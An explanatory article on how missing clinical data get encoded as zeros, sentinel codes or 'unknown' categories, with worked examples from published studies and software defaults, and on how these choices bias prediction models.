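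A decision tree can get this example right without an indicator, because two cut-offs separate the three groups whichever of the four numbers fills the gaps. But suppose the data also contain 50 patients with a measured lactate of 3, 10 of whom die. The average of the measured values is still 3, so a fill of 3 puts the untested patients in the same group as these 50. That group has 650 patients and 40 deaths, and the tree gives all of them a risk of about 6%, although the actual risk for the 50 tested patients is 20%. This is a small-scale version of the problem with the P/F ratio.

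A zero can cause problems for trees too, because a cut-off groups it with the lowest real values. *Prediction Models That Learn to Avoid Missing Values* (2025) gives an example in which one predictor is the volume of the hippocampus, a part of the brain that shrinks in Alzheimer's disease. Many patients had no brain scan, so zero-filling gave them a volume of 0. An ordinary tree, trained only for accuracy, split the patients first on this volume. Unless the cut-off is below the smallest real volume, the tree sends patients without a scan down the same branch as those with the smallest hippocampi. When training penalised reliance on missing values, the resulting tree had a comparable AUROC and never had to use a missing value.

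### Codes that come with the data

The person who trains a model often did not choose the code for missing values, and may not know there is one. Aerts, Kalra and colleagues (2021), in *Quality of Hospital Electronic Health Record (EHR) Data*, examined records of 142,345 visits by 12,503 heart-failure patients at a Barcelona hospital. In the extracted data, 85% of the heights and weights were 0. The zeros appeared when staff converted the records to an international format for measuring the results of care. That format requires a number for height and weight, and the conversion used 0 for missing values. The hospital's own system does not accept 0 for either measurement.

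The team's completeness check counted filled cells, so height and weight both scored 100%. A separate check for values outside the plausible range exposed the problem. Anyone who received the data with only the completeness score would have thought that the hospital had weighed and measured every patient at every visit. This could matter a lot for a heart failure model, because patients gain weight as they retain fluid, and a series such as 82, 0, 85 kilograms would look like a loss of 82 kilograms followed by a gain of 85.

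Other items in the same format use the code 999 for "unknown", so smoking is coded as 0 for no, 1 for yes or 999. A linear model that uses these codes as ordinary numbers multiplies its smoking coefficient by 999 for a patient whose smoking status is unknown, but by 1 for a smoker.

UK Biobank, a study of half a million British volunteers, stores "do not know" and "prefer not to answer" as numbers, most often −1 and −3. Kavaklı and Tek (2026), in *ITU-DESC*, used its data to train a model of dementia risk. They point out that boosted trees may group such a code with the lowest real answer, so a person who declined to say how much difficulty she has with an activity could be grouped with those who answered 0, "no difficulty". To prevent this, they converted the codes to missing values, which changed 3,994,257 values in 1,336 variables.

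Kavaklı and Tek used the written description of each UK Biobank code to decide which negative numbers to delete, because some are valid answers. In some questions, −10 means "less than a year" and −7 means "none of the above". In one set of codes, every value is negative and only −818 marks a refusal.

One misleading code was 0 rather than a negative number. Volunteers took a memory test in which they matched pairs of cards, and the database stored the time each round took. A time of 0 meant that the person had not completed the round. In the first round, people who later developed dementia took a median of 11.2 seconds, and the others took 8.5. Slowness was therefore a warning sign, and a model that treated 0 as a real time would have counted people who had not completed the round as the fastest.

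Sometimes a sentinel code is the right choice. The dementia model uses the age at which a volunteer's mother died, but about 40% of the mothers were still alive at the start of the study, so they had no age at death to impute. Kavaklı and Tek gave these volunteers a code below the youngest recorded age at death, which lets a tree separate living mothers from dead ones with a single cut-off. In a linear model, the same code would place these volunteers next to those whose mothers died youngest, which is close to the opposite of the truth.

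A model may still treat an empty cell as if it held a sentinel code. CatBoost, the program Kavaklı and Tek used for their final model, by default treats a missing value as smaller than every observed one. Leaving cells blank therefore has much the same effect as filling them with −1 in a column of positive numbers.

### Two public teaching datasets

Many people first meet these codes in two small public datasets that students and researchers use to practise prediction. One, the Pima Indians Diabetes Database, comes from a US government research institute and has eight predictors, including blood glucose, blood pressure and number of pregnancies. In *An enhanced diabetes prediction amidst COVID-19 using ensemble models*, Thakur, Gera and colleagues (2023) counted 5 zeros for glucose, 35 for blood pressure and 11 for body mass index. A living person cannot have a blood glucose or body mass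 index of zero. Thakur and colleagues treated the zeros as missing values and replaced them with estimates.

Ganie (2026), in *Explainable Ensemble Boosting Framework for Chronic Disease Risk Prediction*, did the same and also included skin thickness and insulin, but kept the zeros for pregnancies because many women have never been pregnant. The file does not distinguish a zero that means "none" from a zero that means "not measured", so analysts need enough medical knowledge to tell them apart. Treating every zero as missing would erase true information about pregnancies, while keeping every zero would leave some patients with a recorded blood pressure of zero. Two studies of the same data can therefore differ in which values they treat as missing.

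The UCI heart disease data, collected at hospitals in Cleveland, Budapest, Switzerland and Long Beach, are used to predict which patients have narrowed coronary arteries. The Swiss file has zeros in its cholesterol column, which cannot be real measurements. Ghadiri Hedeshi and Saniee Abadeh (2014), in *Coronary Artery Disease Detection Using a Fuzzy-Boosting PSO Approach*, report that the Swiss file has 123 patients, 93.5% of them with heart disease, and more missing values than the files from the other sites. About half of the patients at the other three sites combined have the disease.

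A model trained on the four pooled files with the zeros left in can therefore easily learn that a patient with a cholesterol of zero almost certainly has heart disease. The zero actually identifies a hospital that examined very sick people. Splitting the pooled patients at random puts Swiss patients in both the training set and the test set, so relying on this pattern raises the test score. The pattern would not hold at a clinic where a zero means that a healthy person skipped a blood test. Testing on the Swiss patients alone would be no more informative if the score were plain accuracy, because a model that predicted disease for everyone would be right 93.5% of the time.

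The same data contain another coding error, which has been in circulation since at least 1990 and which good scores have helped to hide. Pattabhi (2026), in *Typical Angina, Reversed*, found that the documentation has the four codes for chest pain backwards. Code 4, which officially means "asymptomatic", marks patients with typical angina, the classic chest pain of heart disease. In Budapest, Switzerland and Long Beach, between 93% and 96% of the patients with code 4 had all three of its defining features. Pattabhi could not run the same check on the raw Cleveland file, because every readable record has −9, another code for "missing", in those three fields, and instead matched the Cleveland data to the tables in the hospital's original 1986 study.

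These chest-pain codes are wrongly named rather than missing, but the error went unnoticed because it barely affected how well models predicted, and stand-in numbers can go unnoticed for the same reason. If an analyst replaces each code k with 5 − k in a logistic model, the coefficient for chest pain changes sign, from +1.10 to −1.10 in one of Pattabhi's examples, but the constant changes to compensate and every patient keeps the same predicted risk. In his tests, the AUROC of logistic regression was identical under both labellings, and that of tree-based models differed by at most 0.002. The error did affect interpretation. Of 32 papers that said which way a type of chest pain affected risk, 25 had the direction wrong, and some offered medical reasons why painless patients should be in the most danger. Pattabhi chose papers likely to discuss the "asymptomatic" label, so the rate in the wider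 literature may be lower. Muzammal Hussain's 2026 audit of these data, *Duplicates, hospital shift and missingness shortcuts*, was among the papers that did not identify the reversal.

### The theoretical case for filling with a constant

A mathematical result nevertheless supports filling every gap in a column with one constant. In *On the consistency of supervised learning with missing values*, Julie Josse and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, the predictions of a model trained on such data approach the best possible as the number of patients grows. Marine Le Morvan and colleagues reached a similar conclusion for almost any way of filling the gaps.

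The idea is simple for a single predictor X with gaps, a set of complete predictors Z and a fill c. The best available prediction depends on whether the patient has a value:

- with a value, P(Y = 1 | X, Z, M = 0)
- without one, P(Y = 1 | Z, M = 1)

If no real patient has the value c, then c appears in the column exactly when M = 1. A single function can therefore give the first probability at every real value and jump to the second at c. An algorithm that can represent such a jump will learn it if it sees enough patients. The decision tree in the lactate example did this with its two cut-offs.

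In practice, the conditions matter more than the theorem. The algorithm must be flexible. A straight line cannot change abruptly between the fill value and the real values, so the zero-filled line would still predict 15.6% for patients with a lactate of 2 even if the analyst had a million patients in the same proportions. The algorithm must also be able to distinguish filled values from real ones. Kavaklı and Tek explain that missing values in a categorical predictor therefore need their own category, since filling them with the most common answer would make them indistinguishable from real answers. They add that the guarantee from Josse and colleagues applies to values missing at random. Le Morvan and colleagues do not need that assumption, but their result also requires a powerful algorithm and unlimited data.

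Real datasets are finite, and the theorem gives no sufficient sample size. With 20 predictors that each have gaps, there are 2²⁰, or about a million, possible combinations of present and absent values. In the worst case, each combination needs its own formula. A hospital with 10,000 patients has no examples of most combinations, so the algorithm has to base its predictions for them on similar ones. Those predictions then depend on where the fill value lies among the real values.

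When missing P/F ratios are filled in with the average, 323.6, a flexible algorithm with unlimited data could learn one risk for that number and another for 323.5, because hardly any patient has a measured ratio of exactly 323.6. But the model that Chen and colleagues trained sorts values into bins, and the 60% of patients with no ratio shared a bin with patients whose ratios were close to the average. If missing ratios are instead coded as an impossible value such as −1, any cut-off between −1 and the lowest real ratio separates the two groups, and finding one doesn't require an enormous dataset.

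More data would not have helped with the heart rates. The theorem guarantees good predictions for new patients who come from the same population as the training patients and whose values go missing for the same reasons. If staff never record a rate between 38 and 125, even a billion patients' records will not contain one, and any curve over that range satisfies the theorem equally well. The guarantee no longer holds once the hospital begins to record normal rates. In Groenwold's simulation, the model overestimated risk for patients with complete data but was almost exactly right on average for new patients with the same kind of gaps as the training patients.

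Kavaklı and Tek object to constant fills even where the theorem holds. A constant works because the algorithm can detect which values are missing, and in UK Biobank that information helps predict dementia. All 37 incomplete predictors in their model were missing more often in people who later developed dementia. Dementia occurred in 1.8% of volunteers with no missing predictors and in 3.6% of those missing three or four. These patterns may reflect how one study ran its assessment centres, and a clinic with different procedures would not reproduce them. To prevent the algorithm from using them, Kavaklı and Tek filled each gap with a value drawn at random from the people who had one.

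Random filling must reduce accuracy somewhat, because a random value contains no information about the person who receives it. When Kavaklı and Tek applied it to an earlier dementia model, the AUROC was 0.841, compared with 0.847 when the software had information about which values were missing. The loss is small, but random filling also weakens the real links between predictors. Nobody has yet tested the new model outside UK Biobank to find out whether hiding which values are missing helps it generalise to other datasets.

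## Zeros in counts, yes/no flags and scores

At the Barcelona hospital, a check for implausible values found the heart-failure patients whose weight appeared as 0 kilograms. This kind of check cannot detect a false zero in "hospital admissions in the past year", because most people really have none. A 0 is equally plausible in a column for diabetes or for the number of abnormal blood results.

A zero under admissions can arise in at least three ways. The patient may have had no admissions, in which case the zero is correct. She may have been admitted before she joined the practice, in a period her record doesn't cover. Or she may have been admitted to a hospital that doesn't send data to the practice.

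How much a zero is worth depends on how likely the record was to show an event if there had been one. Let p be the share of similar patients who had an admission, and s the share of those admissions that the record would show. Among patients with a 0, the share who were in fact admitted is

p(1 − s) / (1 − ps)

Suppose 15% of similar patients were admitted to hospital last year. If the record captures every admission (s = 1), no patient with a 0 was admitted. If the record covers only the last two months of the year and admissions are spread evenly, s is about 1/6 and 12.8% of patients with a 0 were admitted. If the hospital was never linked to the record, s = 0 and the 0 adds no information, so the figure stays at 15%. A model that receives the same 0 in all three cases can only learn an average of these rates.

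Some missing values can be coded as zero with near certainty. *Combining Predictive Models of Mortality and Time-to-Discharge for Improved Outcome Assessment* (2025) coded a missing drug infusion rate as 0 in hourly intensive-care data, because a missing rate meant that no infusion was running. The researchers agreed this rule with the clinical team.

### How counting and joining produce zeros

An event table has one row for each admission and no rows for patients without admissions. To turn it into a predictor, an analyst counts each patient's rows and joins the counts to the full patient list. Here are four invented patients.

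| Patient | What happened in the past year | Rows in the event table | After the join | After filling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | On the practice's list all year, no admission | 0 | blank | 0 |
| B | Joined two months ago, admitted five months ago | 0 | blank | 0 |
| C | On the list all year, admitted to an unlinked hospital | 0 | blank | 0 |
| D | On the list all year, two admissions to a linked hospital | 2 | 2 | 2 |

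The blanks for patients A, B and C were already identical before they were filled, so filling them did not erase the differences between these patients. Telling the patients apart requires the date each one joined and the list of hospitals that send data, and the event table contains neither.

Adding up values can also create zeros, as a join can. Since *Version 0.22.0 (December 29, 2017)*, pandas, a Python package that many analysts use to handle tables, has returned 0 for the sum of a column with only missing values. If a patient's only admission is on file but nobody entered its length, the patient therefore appears to have spent no nights in hospital. Version 0.21 returned a missing value, and earlier versions returned either one, depending on whether the computer had an optional add-on installed. The setting min_count=1 makes the sum missing unless there is at least one real value.

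The same default applies to categories and stretches of time that contain no data. If nurses chart 1,500 ml of urine for Monday and 1,800 ml for Tuesday, and an analyst regroups these totals into 12-hour blocks, pandas gives 1,500, then 0, then 1,800. A model could easily treat the 0 as a sign of kidney failure. When grouping data, pandas also leaves out rows whose group label is missing, as its *missing data* guide explains. An admission without a patient number is therefore not counted, and the patient gets a 0 after the join.

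Other programs can turn correct zeros into missing values. A table of diagnoses consists mostly of zeros, so software often stores it as a sparse matrix, a format that keeps only the other cells. According to the *Frequently Asked Questions* for XGBoost, a widely used program, its tree models treat the omitted cells as missing, while its linear models treat them as zeros. LightGBM, a rival program, also builds trees, but according to its *Advanced Topics*, it treats omitted cells as zeros unless the user chooses an option that turns every zero into a missing value. Switching between the two programs can therefore change the meaning of most of the table, even when the data stay the same.

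The danger is greatest when zeros are coded differently in training and in use. For example, XGBoost might train a tree on a sparse matrix that leaves out zeros, so that they count as missing. One split could have a cut-off above the largest recorded number of admissions, sending every recorded number left and missing values right. If the hospital then supplies new patients' data in an ordinary table with the zeros written out, people who were never admitted fall below the cut-off, go left and receive the risk predicted for people who had been admitted. For Spark, a system for very large datasets, XGBoost puts the zeros back before training and requires the user to state which value means "missing".

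### A stress index with missing items

When a score adds up several yes/no items, false zeros accumulate, so patients with few tests look healthy. *Prediction Modeling from an EHR-Derived Allostatic Load Index with Informatively Missing Biomarkers* (Weavil, Rigdon and Lotspeich, 2026) examines this problem in an index of the wear that long-term stress causes in the body. The index counts the unhealthy results among ten measurements, including blood pressure, body mass index, cholesterol and HbA1c. It comes from a research project on ageing whose staff could ensure that every participant had all ten.

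One study of routine care covered 707 adults aged 18 to 65 who were new to primary care at a North Carolina health system. All of them had a blood pressure reading and all but two had a body mass index. But 57% had no HbA1c result, 99% had no CRP, and only one patient had a measured creatinine clearance, a kidney test. The median number of missing items was four. The traditional index adds up the unhealthy results, so it counts every missing result as healthy.

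Take a patient with four measured items, two of them unhealthy. Expressed as a share, her index depends on the rule for the other six:

- counting missing items as healthy (best-case filling): 2/10 = 0.2
- ignoring missing items: 2/4 = 0.5
- counting missing items as unhealthy (worst-case filling): (2 + 6)/10 = 0.8

A man with all ten measurements, three of them unhealthy, scores 0.3 under all three rules. She therefore looks less stressed than he does under best-case filling and more stressed under the other two.

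Ignoring missing items gives the same score as assuming that they are unhealthy at the same rate as the measured ones. If a patient has four of ten items measured and two are unhealthy, her score is 2/4 = 0.5. Assuming that half of the six missing items are also unhealthy gives (2 + 3)/10, which is also 0.5. This score is too high if her doctor ordered only the tests that seemed likely to be abnormal.

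Across the 707 patients the median index was 0.33 when the team ignored missing items, 0.2 when it counted them as healthy and 0.7 when it counted them as unhealthy. Weavil and colleagues then used each version, together with age and sex, to predict admission to the system's own hospital, which happened to 117 patients. A further model kept two separate counts:

log-odds of admission = a + b × unhealthy items + c × missing items + terms for age and sex

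Both extreme rules are special cases of this formula. If c is 0, a missing item counts as healthy, and if c equals b, it counts as unhealthy. Training can set c to either value or to one in between.

The choice made almost no difference to the logistic regressions' discrimination. All four versions had an AUROC of 0.62 or 0.63 on the training patients, and 0.60 or 0.61 in cross-validation, where each patient's prediction comes from a model trained on other patients. This is partly because three of the ten items were missing for practically everyone, so filling them moved nearly all patients' scores up or down together without changing their order. The index was also a weak predictor of admission, so bad coding could not reduce its discrimination by much.

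Calibration varied much more. The calibration slope is 1 when predicted risks are spread out as they should be, below 1 when they are too extreme, and 0 when they are unrelated to outcomes. In cross-validation, the regressions on the summary index had slopes of 0.77 to 0.81, while a random forest given the two counts had a slope of only 0.19. A regression on the ten separate items, with missing items filled in as unhealthy, had a slope near 0, as did separate models for each combination of missing items. With 117 admissions, these more elaborate models probably fitted noise in the sample.

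Weavil and colleagues suggest choosing whichever summary is easiest to interpret or best fits one's beliefs about the gaps in the data, which is reasonable for a regression like theirs. But they also imagine the index appearing in patients' charts as a single number. The choice of summary would matter a great deal there, because a doctor would react differently to 0.2 and 0.8.

The outcome in this study can also contain false zeros, since a patient admitted to a different hospital counted as not admitted. The team excluded 292 people who arrived less than 90 days before the study ended, because they had little time to be admitted. Even so, the median time between the remaining patients' first and last visits to the system was 52 days, compared with 931 days when earlier care elsewhere was included.

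### "Never" as 99,999 days

Doctors usually have to choose an antibiotic one to three days before laboratory results show which drugs will work. In *ARMD-Predict*, Nateghi Haredasht, Marshall and colleagues (2026) trained XGBoost models to estimate whether each antibiotic would work against a patient's infection, using 7.5 million test results from four American academic medical centres. Much of the input is patient history, such as earlier antibiotics and resistant infections, and the team describes how it coded the absence of such history.

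| Kind of predictor | Example | Code when nothing is recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Count of events | Earlier resistant infections | 0 |
| Yes/no flag | Any antibiotic in the past 30, 90 or 365 days | 0 |
| Time since an event | Days since the last antibiotic | 99,999 |
| Other number | A laboratory value | Left empty; each split learns where to send it |
| Category | Name of the last antibiotic | One "unknown" level |
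| Block of predictors absent at one hospital | Vital signs | Dropped for all four hospitals |

A patient whose only earlier antibiotic was 70 days ago has a count of 1, a time of 70, and flags of 0 for 30 days and 1 for both 90 and 365 days. A patient with no antibiotic on record has a count of 0, a time of 99,999, and 0 for all three flags.

The team used 99,999 days for "never" because it had constrained the models so that the predicted chance that a drug will work cannot fall as more time passes since a patient's last antibiotic or resistant infection. Entering 0 would have put these patients next to those treated on the same day. Leaving the cell empty would have let each split send them in either direction, outside the constraint. Entering 99,999 days, about 274 years, makes "never" the extreme case of "long ago". Sentinel codes like this ruin a straight-line fit, but trees use only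 the order of the values, so the size of the number does no harm here.

The constraint also determines how the model treats patients whose history is recorded elsewhere. If a woman has had three resistant infections, all treated at a hospital outside the four systems, her counts are 0 and her times are 99,999, the most favourable values available. All else being equal, the model must give each antibiotic at least as high a chance of working as it would if her infections were on record. The paper states that the team coded absence differently from zero. This is true of the time variables, but counts and flags are 0 both when there was no event and when there was one the team had no access to.

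These zeros carry a lot of weight. In 13 of the 23 published models, the most influential predictor was one about earlier resistance.

Real zeros caused a different problem, because the records gave the time from each earlier antibiotic to the culture (the sample sent to the laboratory) in whole days. An antibiotic from the same day had the value 0, whether the doctor gave it before or after ordering the culture. The files also listed same-day records first, and the software kept the first row. As a result, the Stanford data listed a same-day antibiotic for 53.8% of orders, and the median time since the last antibiotic was 0 days. After the team removed same-day records, the median was 70 days.

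Many of the same-day drugs were presumably treatment for the infection in question, in which case the model would have been using the doctor's response to an infection to predict that infection. The paper reports how the correction changed the data, but not how it changed the AUROC. The correction can also erase a real earlier dose. If a patient received her first-ever antibiotic in the morning and had a culture taken that afternoon, her time since the last antibiotic changes from 0 to 99,999 days. The team applied the rule to all four systems, even the one with exact times. The paper also cautions that, in the fuller versions of its models, same-day laboratory values may still postdate the order.

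Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues dropped vital signs because one hospital system had none. Filling that system's cells with a constant would have let the models distinguish its patients, much as a cholesterol of zero identifies the Swiss patients in the heart disease data. They left out counts of earlier hospital stays for a similar reason. They kept 610 of 677 candidate columns, so this safeguard removed fairly few, but vital signs could well be useful for a patient with an infection.

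An index of neighbourhood deprivation, for example, was still missing for 44.6% of patients at Mass General Brigham and 22.6% at Stanford, but for only about 5% at the other two systems. Nine in ten patients without the index came from Mass General Brigham or Stanford, so a model can use its absence as a rough sign of where a patient was treated. The team acknowledges that many values were missing, that the amount differed by care setting, and that influential predictors may partly stand in for the hospital or its routines. Adding the patient's hospital as an input changed the median AUROC by less than 0.001, so any leak of hospital identity probably did little for accuracy within these four systems.

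### Severity scores that count an untested organ as normal

Intensive-care units have long deliberately scored missing measurements as normal. The Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA) scores each of six organ systems from 0 (normal function) to 4 (severe failure). The liver score depends on bilirubin, which builds up in the blood when the liver fails. If nobody measures bilirubin, the liver usually gets a 0.

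In *Predictive validity of daily sequential organ failure assessment (SOFA)-2 score*, Helleberg, Sundelin and colleagues (2026) followed this practice for 29,820 admissions to four intensive-care units in Stockholm. On the first day, liver data were missing for 27.7% of admissions and clotting data for 14.2%, while lung and kidney data were rarely missing. The updated score, SOFA-2, predicted death within 30 days with an AUROC of 0.81. Discrimination was worse for both the old and new scores when the team instead used multiple imputation, which estimates each missing value several times from the patient's other data.

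Filling in zero probably did better because the untested patients were mostly the healthier ones, as with the P/F ratio. But the Stockholm team also carried each organ's last score forward when later days lacked data, and just over half of these carried scores were 0. An organ that nobody tested on the first day can therefore count as normal for a week.

Assuming that a missing value is normal is safer for some organs than for others. *Association of Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA) components with mortality* (2022) gave 0 points for missing bilirubin only, on the grounds that doctors measure it when they suspect a liver problem, and excluded patients who lacked any other component. In *Interpretable Recalibration of a Sequential Organ Failure Assessment–Derived Score* (2026), a sensitivity analysis gave patients with one missing value a random number from the normal range. The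 analysis did not do this for oxygen levels in 5,796 stays with mechanical ventilation, because a patient who needs a machine to breathe is unlikely to have healthy lungs.

Whether a missing value can be treated as normal also depends on a unit's resources. *Using the Observational Medical Outcomes Partnership Common Data Model* (2025) describes a joint analysis of intensive-care registries that used another severity score, APACHE II. In the Dutch registry, the analysts gave missing values a weight of 0, presuming that clinicians had considered them normal. In the CCAA registry, a test could be missing because the unit lacked the means to do it, so the analysts were right to use multiple imputation instead. Treating missing values as normal can also be wrong for children. In its review of paediatric scores, *Comparison of pediatric scoring systems for mortality in septic patients* (2020)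 notes that a small child has little blood to spare for testing, so a missing result need not mean that the doctor was unworried.

The rules for handling gaps in SOFA have also changed over time. *The SOFA score* (2019) reports that the developers originally replaced a single missing value with an average of earlier values. SOFA-2 has explicit rules, which *SOFA-2 represents meaningful progress* (2026) describes as a welcome step towards reproducible scores. For example, a fingertip oxygen reading can replace a missing blood gas. The same patient can therefore have different gaps under the old and new versions. Kuzukıran Kocataş (2026), in *SOFA-2 reclassification*, raised this issue with a large comparison of the two versions, in which lung data were unavailable for 30.2% of admissions under one version. If missing lung data score 0, a patient's total can change between versions because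 a reading became usable, even if both versions score the lungs the same way.

### Deaths and strokes filled with zero

A false zero in the outcome changes what the model learns to predict, whereas one in a predictor distorts a single input. *Mitral valve repair versus replacement for endocarditis* (Al-Zubaidi, Shafiq and colleagues, 2025) compared two operations for an infected heart valve in 4,657 patients from a British national database. Data on death in hospital were missing for 2% of patients, on stroke for 12%, on dialysis for 11% and on a second operation to stop bleeding for 8%. The team filled all these gaps with 0, and did the same for several facts about patients and their operations, including kidney injury before surgery (28% missing) and surgery on a second valve (65%).

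Their reason was that whether a value was missing probably depended on the value itself. If staff fill in the stroke field only when a patient has had a stroke, 0 is correct. But a busy unit might leave the whole complications page blank, and then 0 is a guess. The guess matters most for death, because about 93 patients were coded as survivors though nobody had recorded that they survived.

After matching similar patients, Al-Zubaidi and colleagues found strokes in 1% of those who had a repair and 3% of those who had a replacement. Given the rounding, the difference could be as small as a dozen strokes among 2,498 patients. If stroke entries were missing as often for these patients as in the full data, about 300 of them had no entry. The result would hold if unrecorded strokes were few or evenly divided between the two groups, but it could disappear if units that favoured repair also kept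 poorer records.

This was a comparison of treatments, but the same filling makes a prediction model underestimate risk. Suppose staff enter 80% of strokes, regardless of the patient's condition, and the other 20% become zeros. A patient with a true risk of 5% then gets a predicted risk of 4%. Testing on other patients from the same database will not reveal the error, because their strokes are missing at the same rate, so the calibration looks perfect.

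### Diagnosis codes that nobody can recognise as missing

Diagnoses usually reach a model as a row of ones and zeros, with 1 for each code on the patient's record and 0 for every other disease. Han, Nassar and colleagues (2026), in *Imputation of Unknown Missingness in Sparse Electronic Health Records*, call the absent diagnoses "unknown unknowns" because a 0 for diabetes may mean either that the patient doesn't have it or that another provider never shared the diagnosis. Unlike a blank cholesterol field, a 0 doesn't show whether information is missing.

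The researchers could check zeros in one source against another, because an insurer and a care provider had both kept records on many of the same people. The two sources listed different codes for the same patient, and one generally had more codes than the other. The team combined them into reference data for 445,345 patients and 993 codes, then trained a neural network to reconstruct a patient's reference record from the sparser one.

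For each 0, the network estimates from the other codes whether a diagnosis is missing, and it changes the 0 only if the estimate passes a threshold learned for that code. It never deletes a 1. The formula at the start of this section shows why the other codes help. If 10% of patients have diabetes and the record shows 80% of cases, only 2.2% of those with a 0 have the disease. Among patients with codes for obesity and high glucose, perhaps half have diabetes, and by the same calculation 16.7% of those with a 0 have it.

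The thresholds exist because most zeros are correct. Most patients had fewer than 6% of the 993 codes, so treating every 0 as missing means estimating almost the whole table from the few ones. One standard method used this way often produced worse predictions than the untouched data. On a score out of 100 that rewards finding true codes without many false alarms, the raw records averaged 51.9, the best existing method 62.2 and the new network 65.5.

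Filling in missing diagnoses improved prediction by only about half a percentage point over the alternatives, though the gain for hospital readmission was statistically significant. A model trained on the raw zeros can already learn that obesity and high glucose raise the risk, so filling in diabetes adds less than one might expect. Han and colleagues also found that some codes were too rare for the network to learn, and it may add errors when it fills those in. Their method assumes that every 1 is correct, but in Amsterdam some patients listed as having type 2 diabetes turned out not to have it. A diagnosis missing from both the insurer's and the provider's records presumably also stayed a 0 in the reference data.

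### Recording what a zero covers

Most hospitals have no second set of records to compare, but they can still give the model the facts that distinguish one zero from another. These facts are often easy to obtain, and for the four patients above, two more columns are enough to record them.

| Patient | Admissions | Months of the past year on record | All local hospitals linked |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 12 | yes |
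| B | 0 | 2 | yes |
| C | 0 | 12 | no |
| D | 2 | 12 | yes |

A tree can now treat the three zeros differently. A regression needs a product term as well as months on record, such as months × (1 if there were no admissions), so that a zero has a larger effect when the history is longer. Without the product, the effect of months on record is the same for patients with and without admissions.

Keeping both the count and the length of the history avoids two problems with dividing one by the other. Division turns one admission in two months into six a year, and it still gives patients A and B a rate of zero. The length of the history can itself predict the outcome, and some groups of patients have shorter histories than others, so the extra column's effect on the model should also be monitored.

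The column for linked hospitals has to come from the list of data connections and their start dates. If an analyst instead marks a hospital as linked whenever the patient has an event from it, the column won't show whether a patient with a zero had no events or the hospital wasn't linked. When several hospitals or pharmacies send data, each needs its own flag.

For scores, the proportion of measured items that are unhealthy is better than a sum when the missing items probably resemble the measured ones. The proportion is unreliable when few items were measured. For example, a patient with one unhealthy result out of three has the same 0.33 as a patient with three out of nine. Adding the number of missing items lets the model distinguish these patients. This didn't improve the AUROC of the regressions in North Carolina, and the random forest that used it was badly calibrated, so it is worth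 trying but may not improve predictions.

Diagnoses and drugs can follow a similar rule. The German hospital project calls a disease absent only if the same stay has at least one other diagnosis, which works because the other diagnosis shows that somebody coded the stay. For drugs, a flag showing whether each ward was connected to the server would distinguish patients who took no drugs from those whose drug records never reached the project.

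## "Unknown" and "no information" as categories

Smoking status is a categorical variable whose values are never, former and current smoker. An analyst can code a blank field as a fourth category, "unknown". A formula cannot multiply a word by a coefficient, so software converts each category into a row of zeros and ones, a step called one-hot encoding.

| Smoking status | Never | Former | Current | Unknown |
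|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never smoked | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Former smoker | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Current smoker | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Blank | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The four columns always add up to 1, so a regression with a constant needs only three of them. Analysts usually leave out "never", which becomes the reference category:

log-odds of death = a + b × former + c × current + d × unknown

For never smokers, all three columns are 0 and the log-odds equal a. Each coefficient is the difference in log-odds between one group and the never smokers.

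If the analyst also leaves out the "unknown" column, patients with a blank field have zeros in both remaining columns, as never smokers do. The table below shows the effect in 1,000 invented patients.

| Smoking status | Patients | Deaths | Coefficient with "unknown" column | Predicted risk | Coefficient without it | Predicted risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 400 | 20 | 0 (reference) | 5% | 0 (reference) | 8.3% |
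| Former | 250 | 25 | 0.75 | 10% | 0.20 | 10% |
| Current | 150 | 30 | 1.56 | 20% | 1.01 | 20% |
| Unknown | 200 | 30 | 1.21 | 15% | 0 (merged with never) | 8.3% |

The merged model overestimates the risk of never smokers and predicts little more than half the true risk for the unknown group. It also makes smoking look less harmful, because the comparison group for current smokers now includes 200 patients at higher risk. The odds ratio for current smokers falls from 4.75 to 2.75, although their predicted risk is still correct.

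Software can cause this merger without anyone choosing it. When pandas encodes a column with its get_dummies function, a missing value gets a 0 in every column unless the user sets dummy_na=True. This does no harm in a plain regression that keeps all three named columns, because the row of zeros is still unique and the unknown patients become the reference group. But if the user also tells pandas to drop the first category, which is "current" in alphabetical order, patients with a blank field become indistinguishable from current smokers. In the invented data, the model would assign both groups a risk of 17.1%.

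The merger can also happen after training. Suppose every training patient had a smoking status, and the hospital then sends a patient marked "unknown". By default, *OneHotEncoder* in the Python library scikit-learn stops with an error. Many users choose the "ignore" setting instead, which fills the patient's smoking-status columns with zeros. If the encoder has dropped a reference category, the patient gets the same code as that category. By default, the companion library category_encoders encodes missing and unfamiliar values like any other category.

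Some analysts merge the groups on purpose. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting 5-Year Mortality in Non–Small-Cell Lung Cancer*, trained a neural network on Korean registry data. They recoded an unknown smoking history as "never smoked" and an unknown performance status (a rating of how well a patient copes with daily activities) as 0, the best rating. A second version that kept both unknowns as categories had a lower AUROC on 465 test patients (0.865 versus 0.879, a statistically significant difference), so merging does not always harm discrimination. But the team had tuned the architecture for the first version, and the AUROC does not reliably show whether predicted risks are too low for patients nobody assessed. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the recoding may have made their survival predictions too optimistic.

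### What the coefficient on "unknown" measures

In the invented data, the coefficient on "unknown" lies between those for former and current smokers. It would be natural to conclude that most of these patients have smoked, but the coefficient only compares the average risk of everyone with a blank field to that of never smokers. If a share w₁ of the blanks arose for one reason, among patients with risk r₁, a share w₂ for another, and so on, then

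risk when status is unknown = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + …

Suppose 100 of the 200 patients are healthy never smokers whom nobody asked, and their risk is 5%. The other 100 were too ill to answer, and their risk is 25%. The average is 15%, which is wrong for every patient. The coefficient depends on the proportion of each kind of patient in the group.

| What staff do | Healthy, not asked | Too ill to answer | Average risk | Coefficient |
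|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original practice | 100 | 100 | 15% | 1.21 |
| Nurses ask 60 of the healthy patients | 40 | 100 | 19.3% | 1.51 |
| Reception stops asking 300 other never smokers | 400 | 100 | 9% | 0.63 |

Each patient's risk is the same in all three rows, and the risk among recorded never smokers stays at 5%. Only the staff's recording habits differ, yet the odds ratio for "unknown" ranges from 1.9 to 4.5.

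### Unrecorded status in a tuberculosis programme

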